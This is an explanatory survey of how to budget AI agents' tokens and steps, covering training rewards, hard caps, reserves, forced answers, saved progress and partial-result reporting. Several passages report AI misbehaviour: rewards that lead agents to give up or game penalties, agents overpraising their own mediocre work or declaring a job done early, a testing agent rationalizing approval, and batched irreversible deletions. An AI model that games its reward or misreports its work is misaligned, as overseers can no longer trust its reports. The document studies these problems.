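Gate and Trunc, which give the same rewards in the example above, offer the closest comparison between letting runs finish and cutting them off. Gate's shortfall was 4.2 points smaller than Trunc's, and it came within 2 points of the best scheme about twice as often. The researchers' explanation is that the steps past the limit provide extra examples of what to avoid. This is plausible but untested. Their method discards some below-average material to keep it to at most a quarter of each batch, so many of those extra steps may never have reached the model.

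Trunc also used less computing than the other schemes, because all of them had the same number of training updates and Trunc never generates the steps past the limit. Training two other schemes for 200 updates instead of 120 improved success within budget at many budgets. Trunc might therefore recover some of its deficit if the computing it saves were spent on more updates.

Most of the results come from a single training run for each scheme and setting. To measure the effect of chance, the researchers repeated Linear-Mag and Sigmoid-Gate twice with the larger model and step budgets. The three Linear-Mag runs differed by about 10 points at intermediate budgets, and the Sigmoid-Gate runs by a few points. Sigmoid-Gate generally stayed ahead except at the loosest budgets. The poor result for Linear-Mag therefore does not appear to be due to chance, and the gap between Gate and Trunc is suggestive.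 The top four schemes are less than a point apart, so their order could easily change.

### Staying within budget without enforcement

To measure compliance, the researchers let every test run continue past its budget. Telling the untrained models their budget did not reliably keep them within it. The larger one ended within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs, and at a generous limit of 36 steps the two models solved only 37% and 19% of tasks within budget. Some of this reflects weak ability at AppWorld rather than poor budgeting. The model trained only on success is a fairer baseline, and its spending hardly changed with the stated budget even though it had the same counter.

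Gate-Neg generally had the highest compliance, as expected from its harsh penalty. It was the best scheme at 16.1% of budgets, the second-highest share, but its average shortfall was 6 points. Lamb and colleagues suggest that an agent trained this way may become hesitant near the limit and give up some successes to avoid a violation.

No scheme produced perfect compliance, so an operator with a strict budget still needs a hard cap in the harness. For operators who don't enforce a cap, the size of an overrun also matters. Gate and Gate-Neg had comparatively small overruns, even though neither deducts more for a large overrun than for a small one. Overruns in BabyAI were generally worst at the tightest budgets.

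When the researchers counted every success, including those over budget, agents that spent more tended to solve more tasks. The training schemes affect how well an agent uses its budget, but a small budget still limits what it can do.

The agents saved steps partly by putting several app calls into one block of code. At a budget of 10 steps, the larger model averaged about 1.9 calls per step under Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual, and about 1.5 to 1.6 at a budget of 32. The model trained only on success made about one call per step at every budget. All of them were given the same advice to combine calls, so the reward used in the other three methods seems to have taught the agents to follow it. In one BabyAI run with seven turns allowed, the agent sent a seven-move trip to a second door as a single action and finished in four.

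Combining actions saves steps but not app calls, and the agent sees no results between the actions. AppWorld's instructions tell agents to write small pieces of code and make sure everything works before any irreversible change, while the step-budget prompt tells them to combine calls that don't depend on each other. In one training run, an agent with two steps left put several delete calls into one block. If the first deletion had revealed a mistake, the agent couldn't have stopped the others. The published results don't show how often combining actions caused harm, but an operator who limits steps should expect more of it.

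The agents also adjusted to budgets they hadn't seen in training. The larger model was trained on budgets of 10 to 29 steps and tested on budgets of 4 to 36. On a harder set of 417 AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps, its success kept rising beyond 29 steps. The better schemes kept most of their advantage over the baselines on these tasks and on 3,116 scenarios from ASTRA, a personal-assistant benchmark. Lamb and colleagues had adapted ASTRA to AppWorld's Python interface and used almost the same instructions, so the ASTRA result shows transfer to new tasks and tools but not to a new interface or very different instructions.

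The step, call and token prompts each included advice on how to save that resource, and no experiment tested the prompts without the advice. The gains can therefore be attributed only to the combination of counter, advice and reward. The token budgets were also tiny, at 896 to 3,904 generated tokens for the larger model.

### Penalties on the length of an answer

Researchers developed most of these penalties for single answers, where a model reasons without tools. The best known comes from *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that cut off answers at 20,480 tokens. Penalising every truncated answer adds noise to training, because sound reasoning may lose points just for being long.

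The team first left truncated answers out of the training update altogether, a step called masking. This raised a Qwen2.5-32B model's score on AIME24 from 30% to 36%. After another change had brought the score to 38%, a gradual penalty raised it to 41%. For an answer of L tokens, the penalty is:

- 0 if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1 if L is greater than 20,480

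A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The team added its changes one after another, so the 3-point gain may depend on the earlier changes.

Linear-Mag adapts this penalty but starts it later. In *DAPO*, the penalty builds up before the limit and is followed by a hard cut-off, whereas in Linear-Mag it starts at the budget and builds up until the agent has spent twice that amount. Linear-Mag's last place is therefore evidence against a weak penalty that starts only when the budget is gone, but it provides little evidence about a penalty that builds up before a hard limit.

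Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow a length stated in the prompt, such as "Think for 1,000 tokens". The requested length N varied between 100 and 4,000. Their first reward, for matching the length exactly, was

R − 0.0003 × |N − n|

where n is the length the model used. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3 points.

Their second reward treats N as a maximum:

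R × (0.0003 × (N − n) + 0.5), held between 0 and 1

Under the second reward, a correct answer that exactly meets the limit earns 0.5. If the rate is the same as in the first reward, 0.0003 per token, finishing 500 tokens early raises this to 0.65 and going 500 tokens over lowers it to 0.35. A wrong answer earns 0, so a correct answer slightly over the limit earns more than a wrong one within it. Aggarwal and Welleck chose a gradual penalty because a hard cut-off would give every answer in some groups the same reward, and the model learns nothing from such groups.

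The trained model's average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics and within 20% to 40% on other subjects. Individual answers may miss by more, because long and short answers cancel out in the average. Even so, the model followed its limits much more closely than the version of s1 fine-tuned on stated token limits, which largely ignored them. That version's training did not penalise overruns. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, Aggarwal and Welleck also report accuracy 20 to 25 points higher than budget forcing achieved with their starting model. A model seems to plan shorter reasoning better if it has trained for the limit than if the harness interrupts it.

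At least one commercial model was trained with this method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact-length reward and about 100 with the maximum-length reward, for limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### The case for plain truncation

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that researchers have blamed truncation for problems caused by the training method. The NVIDIA team gave a reward of zero to every answer longer than 4,000 tokens and identified three problems that followed.

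At first, all 16 answers to nearly half the questions earned zero reward, mostly because they were too long, so the model learned nothing from those questions. Truncation also made rewards vary more, which distorted the scores because the usual method divides each group's scores by that variation. The model's reasoning became less varied, partly because the method limited how much it could learn from unlikely words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of thought.

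The researchers replaced questions whose answers all earned the same reward, scaled the scores over a whole batch instead of a group, and loosened the limit on learning from unlikely words. With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model's average answer shrank from 7,747 tokens to 2,405 across five mathematics benchmarks. Its accuracy rose slightly on all five, for example from 93.6% to 94.2% on MATH.

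They then used the improved method to train the same model with each of several softer penalties, including the maximum-length reward from Aggarwal and Welleck. The penalties produced different trade-offs between length and accuracy, but none was clearly better than truncation on both. Truncation also took much less training time, because the model had to write its long answers in full under the two gradual penalties with no hard limit.

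This seems to conflict with Gate's lead over Trunc, and the training method can't fully explain why. Gate and Trunc give the same rewards in groups where every run overspends, so a method that handles those groups better would help both. Also, the agent study had already removed the scaling by group variation.

The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. Long mathematical reasoning contains a lot of rechecking, and in the DLER results the 7-billion-parameter model dropped more than two-thirds of it without losing accuracy. An agent in AppWorld has to read each app's documentation and fetch the user's data before it can act, so fewer of its steps are optional and it has to learn to combine or reorder them. Seeing how a run continued after the limit may therefore teach it more.

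The two studies also had different goals. In the DLER study, Liu and colleagues wanted a model that gives short answers, so they trained it with one main length limit and measured its accuracy while allowing up to 32,000 tokens. The agent study tested whether a single model could adjust to many stated budgets, and counted only successes within each budget. Truncation may work well for shortening a model's usual answers without teaching it to adjust to a budget stated in the prompt. This is still a hypothesis, because neither study tested the other's task.

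### What a fixed cap costs when the budget grows

A model that has learned to work within a small budget may be unable to use a larger one. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on mathematics with a fixed cap, which they did not mention in the prompt. Any answer the cap cut off earned zero. They then tested each model with its training cap and with much larger ones.

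Training with a 4,000-token cap improved Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on AIME problems by 34.8 percentage points at that length. When both the trained and original models could use 64,000 tokens, the trained model scored 30.2 points lower. It used about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with about 27,000 for the original. All 18 training runs, covering three models with two caps and three random seeds each, showed the same reversal. Using "Wait" to push the trained model to keep going didn't restore its accuracy.

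Zavidnyi and colleagues also compared several ways of treating the truncated answers, using a cap of 8,000 tokens:

| Treatment of truncated answers in training | Accuracy with 8,000 tokens | Accuracy with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Zero reward | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| Masking | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| Gradual penalty over the last 512 tokens | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Forcing an answer at the cap and grading it | 7.0% | 77.2% |

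No treatment did well with both large and small budgets. The gradual penalty, modelled on the one in *DAPO*, did worse than zero reward at both lengths, although the margins of error are about 10 points and each treatment had only one training run. Forcing and grading an answer preserved nearly all of the model's ability to use a large budget but did not teach it to work within a small one.

Masking helped in one study and lowered accuracy at the training cap in the other, probably because the caps were so different. The ByteDance system allowed over 20,000 tokens and was meant to improve accuracy, so leaving out truncated answers removed a source of noise. In the other study, the original Qwen3.5-4B reached the 8,000-token cap on 95% of AIME answers. If its answers to the training questions were nearly as long, masking would have removed many of the examples from which it could learn to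 be brief.

The loss of accuracy also occurs without reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers of up to about 4,000 tokens. Training on answers that had ended naturally raised its accuracy with 64,000 tokens slightly, to 83.0%. Accuracy fell to 40.4% when the training answers were longer ones that the researchers had cut to about 4,000 tokens, each with a correct forced conclusion. The damage seems to come from examples in which the reasoning stops before it is finished.

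A fixed cap can still be worthwhile when long reasoning adds little. At the largest budget, the model trained with an 8,000-token cap was only 2.2 points less accurate than the original on GPQA Diamond, and it used less than half as many tokens. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, it was only 1.0 point less accurate and used about a fifth as many tokens.

In the DLER study, the 7-billion-parameter model showed no such loss with 32,000 tokens available. The study's changes to the optimisation method may have prevented it. The model may also have had less accuracy to lose, since before this training it scored 55.4% on AIME24, using 13,000 tokens on average. When Liu and colleagues trained a stronger 8-billion-parameter model with truncation, its AIME24 score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attribute this to the limited quality of public training data, and recovered the loss by merging the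 trained model with the original.

Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest that stating the budget during training might avoid the problem, because the model can then recognise the cap as a condition instead of learning it as a permanent habit. The agent study offers some support, since its agents trained with six stated budgets and their success rose with the budget, even slightly beyond the largest one. But that last increase was only from 29 steps to 36, whereas the single-answer models fell behind when their allowance grew eightfold, from 8,000 tokens to 64,000.

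### Rewards that make giving up attractive

Gate-Neg's side effect also occurs in training for single answers. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a reward of −1 for any answer over the maximum length, which penalizes running over more than being wrong. A model that is likely to exceed the limit can then earn a higher reward by guessing.

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies a related problem when training a controller that manages a model's reasoning. If the penalty covers only overspending, the controller can avoid it by ending questions it hasn't solved. The paper proposes penalising a wrong answer for unused budget as well as for overspending, with a margin of 10% around the limit. In the example with 20 steps, the run that failed at step 15 would lose points for the five steps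 it left unused.

Some tasks are impossible within the budget, and an agent that recognises this early should stop and report it. A penalty for unused budget could instead teach the agent to use up the rest. To avoid this, the reward would have to distinguish between an agent that gave up too soon and one that was right to stop, which requires some knowledge of whether the task was still feasible.

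*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to cut the same chain of reasoning at several lengths and check the answer at each. The method rewards extra tokens that turn a wrong answer into a right one, penalizes those that do the reverse, and scores the rest at zero. This favors reasoning that reaches a correct answer early and keeps it. Grading an agent this way would take more work, because the harness would have to save and test the state of the files or accounts at each point.

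Lamb and colleagues used all-or-nothing rewards throughout. A run that had finished nine-tenths of a task when it reached the limit earned the same as one that had done nothing, and in most of the schemes so did every failed run within budget. ASTRA's original scoring measures how closely an agent's actions match a set of milestones, but the researchers counted any score of 0.8 or more as success and the rest as failure. Their ranking therefore applies to operators who have no use for unfinished work. If partial results had earned some reward, an agent might have learned to save its progress before the limit, and both the hard cut-off and the penalties might have performed differently.

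## Ending a run with a usable partial result

An operator who can use unfinished work has four main ways to get it from a run that stops early. The harness can reserve part of the budget for wrapping up, make the agent answer from the evidence it has, have it save its progress as it works, or pause at the cap so that a person can extend or end the run. These methods work best in combination, and each has drawbacks.

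### Holding back a reserve

An agent can't write a final report if its last turn used up the budget. The harness therefore has to stop ordinary work while the budget still covers one more turn and the report. Suppose a turn can take up to 9,000 tokens and the report takes 3,000. With 12,000 tokens left, the agent can take one more turn and still write the report. With 11,000 left, a long turn would leave only 2,000, so winding down has to begin at about 12,000. If M is the most that one turn can use and R is the length of the report, the harness should allow another turn only if

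tokens left ≥ M + R

The agent gives up the work it could have done with the reserved tokens. In this example, the reserve takes up 24% of a 50,000-token budget but only 2.4% of a 500,000-token one. An agent that starts its report with 11,000 tokens left will leave about 8,000 unused. A lower token limit for each response would shrink the reserve but cut off more responses in the middle of a tool call.

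If the cap counts resent input, the reserve has to grow during the run. In the earlier example, each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, and the cap is 500,000 tokens of input and output combined. Without a reserve, the agent completes 21 steps and hits the cap during step 22. A 3,000-token report after step 20 would use 45,000 tokens, because the request for it includes 42,000 tokens of history. After step 21, only 27,500 tokens would be left, so the agent has to stop one step earlier to leave room for the report.

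### Forcing an answer from the evidence so far

In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li and colleagues describe a search method that includes a forced answer. The agent answers questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. The harness keeps a tree of unfinished attempts instead of following one line of search. After each step, the same model, acting as a critic, scores the attempt from 0.1 to 1 by how likely it is to lead to a correct answer.

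The harness then picks an attempt to continue. Each attempt's chance of being picked is proportional to its score raised to the power 1/r, where r is the fraction of the budget left, so the search narrows to the higher-scoring attempts as the budget runs down. For example, if two attempts score 0.6 and 0.3, the harness picks the better one 67% of the time with the full budget left, 80% with half left and 97% with a fifth left.

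If the agent still has no answer when its tool calls run out or only 20% of its tokens remain, the harness uses a "backstop". It selects the unfinished attempt with the highest score and prompts the model to answer immediately from the evidence in that attempt, without tools.

The 20% serves as a reserve, but it isn't always large enough. GPT-OSS-20B's smallest budget was 2,000 tokens, so the backstop applied when 400 were left, while a single response could use 512. A response that began with 450 tokens left could use up the whole reserve. With the largest budget, 8,000 tokens, the reserve was 1,600, so this problem was much less likely.

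Li and colleagues tested parts of the method with GPT-OSS-20B, ten tool calls and 4,000 tokens. The results are averages over four sets of questions, and F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer:

| Version | Exactly correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs and a majority vote | 26.8% | 36.3% |
| Tree, with attempts picked at random | 21.5% | 28.0% |
| Tree with scores | 30.9% | 40.3% |
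| Tree with scores and narrowing | 38.8% | 50.2% |

Narrowing the search added 7.9 percentage points to the share of exactly correct answers. None of these versions isolates the backstop, so the test can't show how much the forced answer contributes.

With the smallest budget, the tree search got 33.8% of questions exactly right, and a majority vote over separate runs got 19.4%. The tree search's forced answer may explain part of this gap, because the vote counted only completed runs. If none finished in time, the question presumably counted as wrong. Adding a forced answer to the separate runs would show how much of the gap comes from better searching.

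Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research*, use a similar ending for an agent that looks things up in long records, such as past conversations. The agent searches folders and reads files for up to 20 rounds, stopping sooner if it judges that it has enough evidence. Either way, the same final step gathers the relevant evidence and its sources for the model that writes the answer. If the agent runs out of rounds, it gives its best answer from what it has found.

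Few questions reached the cap when it was set at 20. None did in two of the four tests, 0.4% did in the third, and 4.7% did in the fourth, HotpotQA. Yan and colleagues point out that the answers to these questions aren't necessarily wrong, but don't report how accurate they were separately.

Their tests with tighter caps give some indirect evidence. Performance improved as the cap rose from 5 rounds to 20, with smaller gains at the higher caps. With 20 rounds available, the agent took more than five on 56% of HotpotQA questions, so a five-round cap would probably have forced an answer on about half the questions. Those forced answers were probably less accurate on average than those it would have reached by continuing.

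A forced answer uses few tokens, but it can be a guess that looks like a finding. It also helps little when the task is to change something. Li and colleagues tested only question answering, and note that longer tasks often involve irreversible actions.

### Saving progress as the work proceeds

A coding agent can leave working code behind even if it hasn't finished the whole program. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes what went wrong when Claude Opus 4.5 had to build a web app from a short prompt over many context windows. The agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature, leaving it half-written and undocumented. In the next session, the agent spent a lot of time guessing what had happened and getting the app to work again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session might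 see that some features existed and declare the job done.

Anthropic's solution was to have an "initializer" agent prepare the project in the first session. It creates:

- a list of required features, each with steps for testing it and a mark that says it is failing (a copy of the claude.ai website had over 200)
- a progress file in which later sessions record what they did
- a script that sets up the working environment
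- a first commit in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files

Each later session makes limited progress and has to leave the code in a "clean state", with no major bugs and enough documentation for someone else to continue. According to a summary in *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, the agent first reads the progress file and Git history, then builds one feature, tests it in a browser, commits the code and updates that feature's mark. The team preferred JSON, a structured format, for the feature list, according to AI Engineer's (2026) notes on a talk about the method. JSON is less prone to stray edits than Markdown, a simple text format, according to the *Seven Mental* summary.

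If an agent tests and commits each feature as it finishes it, a cut-off loses only the work on the current feature. Suppose each of ten features takes 10,000 tokens to build and 1,000 to test and commit. Testing and committing then add 10,000 tokens to the run, but a cut-off loses at most 11,000. An agent that tests and commits only at the end could lose all its work.

The last commit may also be more useful than the files at the cut-off. SWE-agent's harness submitted unfinished edits, and few of them fixed the issue. A harness could instead return the last tested version and attach the newer edits separately.

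The feature list is only as reliable as the tests behind it. In follow-up work, Anthropic found that agents tended to praise their own work confidently even when it was mediocre, so it assigned testing to a separate agent that clicked through the app like a user. Before each stage of the build, the building and testing agents agreed on criteria for calling it done, such as the 27 for a game-making program's level editor. At first the testing agent found real problems but then rationalized approving the work, and Anthropic had to revise the agent's prompt several times to make it stricter.

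That harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent. The figure also covers planning, testing and a more ambitious program, so saving progress alone should cost far less.

Git can restore files, but it can't unsend an email or reverse a payment. When a task includes actions like these, the agent can sequence them so that a cut-off does less damage. In the earlier flight example, the agent could book the new flight before cancelling the old one. A cut-off between the two actions would then leave the customer with an extra booking to cancel instead of no flight.

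### Pausing for a person

The harness can also pause at the cap and let a person decide whether to approve a larger budget or end the run. It saves the conversation and the working environment so that the pause loses no work, and it shows the person how far the task has got.

The main drawback is the delay, since a run that reaches its cap at 2 a.m. may stand still until morning. By then, logins may have expired, prices may have changed and other people may have edited the same files, so the agent should recheck anything that could be out of date before it continues. The provider's cache will probably have expired too. At the sample prices given earlier for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a history of 100,000 tokens costs about 1 cent to read from the cache and 25 cents to write to it again, which is little compared with the cost of the person's time.

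The person also has to judge whether the run is worth continuing. Most of the models Ramp tested as approvers did little better than guessing when they saw only the state of the work. People may do better, but they still need useful information, so the harness should reserve some of the budget for a short report before it pauses. Agents also tend to underestimate the tokens they still need, so the person could grant a small extension tied to a specific result, such as a passing test, and decide again when the agent has used it.

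Timing matters as well, because a pause between two linked actions leaves them half done until someone replies.

### Interruptible and contract algorithms

Computer scientists were working on this problem by the late 1980s, when Dean and Boddy, among others, studied "anytime algorithms", which trade computing time for answer quality. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) divides these into interruptible algorithms, which have an answer ready whenever they are stopped, and contract algorithms, which must be given their running time in advance and may have no answer before it is up.

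Contract algorithms are often easier to design than interruptible ones, and Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, suggested a way to convert the first kind into the second. The computer runs the contract algorithm repeatedly, doubling the time allowed for each run. If someone interrupts, it returns the result of the longest completed run.

Suppose an agent works this way with budgets of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, which add up to 63,000. The worst time to stop it is just before the last run ends, when it has used almost 63,000 tokens but the operator gets only the result of the 16,000-token run. The ratio of total tokens to useful tokens is then 63/16, or about 3.9. Stopping just after the last run ends lowers the ratio to 63/32, or about 2.

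In general, if the last run has length 2ⁿ, all the runs together take 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 and the run before it took 2ⁿ⁻¹. The worst ratio is

(2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 4 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

This ratio approaches 4 as the runs get longer. An operator who stops the agent after T tokens can therefore count on a result at least as good as a single run planned for T/4 tokens would give.

Doubling the length of each run gives the best guarantee. If each run is c times as long as the one before, the worst ratio of total time used to the length of the longest finished run approaches c²/(c − 1), which is 4.5 for c = 1.5, 4 for c = 2 and 4.5 for c = 3. Slower growth uses too much time on the earlier runs, while faster growth puts too much into a last run that may never finish. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing, 1999) showed that no sequence of runs on a single processor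 can guarantee a ratio below 4.

Bernstein and colleagues found the best ratio for m processors working in parallel:

(m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m

This ratio is about 2.6 for two processors and 2.1 for three. Running agents in parallel helps with a time limit but not with a token limit, because two agents use twice as many tokens as one in the same time. Counted in tokens, the ratio for two agents is about 5.2.

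The factor of 4 also roughly indicates how much an agent gains from knowing its budget. An agent that knows it has 63,000 tokens can plan one run of that length, while one that doesn't know can guarantee only the result of a run about a quarter as long. Partial information can help too. Zilberstein and colleagues also worked out schedules for deadlines with known probabilities, and later papers such as *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) study schedules that use a forecast of when the interruption will come.

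### How agents differ from these algorithms

Some agent tasks can be stopped at almost any point and still leave a useful result. An agent that speeds up a program can keep its fastest correct version, and an agent that collects the addresses of 200 companies can hand over the first 120. Other tasks, such as a database migration or a change to a function used in forty files, may be useless when half done, so the agent has to choose an approach it can finish within its budget. An agent can sometimes divide such a task into smaller ones, for example by writing a complete one-page report before it attempts ten pages.

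Agents only roughly meet the assumptions behind the factor of 4. Bernstein and colleagues assume that a longer run never gives a worse result, but agents can damage good work. When Anthropic had an agent revise website designs 5 to 15 times, the developer regularly preferred a middle version over the last one. Saving every version prevents this loss, but someone then has to identify the best one.

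Unlike a contract algorithm, which finishes on time, an agent told to use 8,000 tokens may use 12,000. The harness would have to enforce each run's budget, and a run it cut off might leave no result.

Under the doubling schedule, every run starts from scratch. The factor of 4 is therefore too high for an agent that can reuse its notes and code, a possibility Bernstein and colleagues left for future work. But an agent that has already sent emails or booked flights can't start from scratch.

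### Hard caps, advisory budgets and both together

An operator can use a hard cap alone, an advisory budget alone, or an advisory budget set somewhat below a hard cap. The table compares their likely losses, based on results from separate studies and reasoning about how the limits work rather than on a single test.

| Limit | Work lost | Overspending | Systems left half changed |
|---|---|---|---|
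| Hard cap alone | Anything since the last save | At most about one call | Likely if the cut-off falls between linked actions |
| Advisory budget alone | Little from cut-offs, but the agent may reduce the task or stop early | No upper limit | Less likely, because the agent can finish what it started |
| Advisory budget below a hard cap | Little, if the agent winds down in time | Above the advisory budget, but not far above the hard cap | Mainly if the agent continues to the hard cap |

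A hard cap can cause much smaller losses when the agent sees a counter with advice, as in the coding test by Liu and colleagues. Nabi and colleagues found that agents can greatly overrun a budget that is only advisory.

Using both limits seems best for most tasks, but the agent needs enough budget to wind down. In the same study, telling agents about an enforced budget didn't help when the budget allowed only about two attempts.

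The limit the agent is told should be lower than the hard cap by at least the size of the reserve. With a hard cap of 100,000 tokens and a reserve of 12,000, the operator could tell the agent that it has 88,000. When the agent reaches that number, the harness could remove the tools for starting new work and keep those for saving, testing and undoing changes. If the agent knew about the other 12,000 tokens, it might not leave them in reserve, because some models keep working until the last action they know they have.

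An agent should start a set of linked actions only if it has enough tokens left to finish them all and write its report. If cancelling a flight and booking another can take 4,000 tokens each, and the report takes 3,000, the agent should have at least 11,000 left before it cancels the flight.

Companies also use hard caps to stop agents that get stuck. *Building an internal agent* describes an agent with an adjustable cap on tool calls "to avoid agents spinning out". The agent also uses compaction, which makes it more likely to finish tasks that involve a lot of data.

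### Giving credit for unfinished work

Developers more often claim that their agents finish gracefully than measure whether they do. Anthropic's task budgets, the backstop in the tree search and the forced answers in the memory system could all help a run end well, but their developers have published no separate tests of whether they do.

Li and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both vary the limit and report F1 scores, which give partial credit only for words that the final answer shares with the correct one. If a question requires two facts and the agent finds one, it gets no credit for that fact unless its answer happens to share words with the correct one. Most of the coding studies give no credit for unfinished work.

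A better test would run the same agents on the same tasks under several caps, and grade whatever they left at the cut-off against a list of requirements. Suppose agent A solves four tasks out of ten and leaves nothing useful on the other six, while agent B solves three and meets half the requirements, on average, on the other seven. A scores higher under all-or-nothing scoring (40% to 30%), but B scores higher with partial credit (65% to 40%).

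Partial credit can mislead if it rewards parts that nobody can use. A migration that stops after nine of its ten steps may leave the database unreadable, which is worse than not starting. The people who would use the work should therefore help set the value of each part, and the scoring should subtract points for damage.

### Stating what is missing

A partial result can do harm if the recipient thinks it is complete. Li and colleagues prompt for a one-line final answer with no extra text, so a reader can't distinguish a forced guess from a well-supported answer. Yan and colleagues publish an example output with fields for the answer, its sources and notes, but none for whether the agent ran out of rounds. The harness has this information in both cases and could add it automatically.

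At a minimum, a partial result should state:

- why the run ended
- what the agent finished and how it checked the work
- what is missing, untested or uncertain
- any action outside the conversation that is still incomplete, such as an unpaid booking
- where the saved work is and what remains to be done next

For example, a coding agent might report that it reached its token budget after tracing a bug to the date parser, and that the last commit contains a test that reproduces the bug but no fix.

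Anthropic's feature list makes part of this report easier to produce. Every feature starts marked as failing, so any feature without a passing mark is unfinished or unchecked. If the harness cuts off the agent before it can write a report, the person or agent that takes over still has the list.
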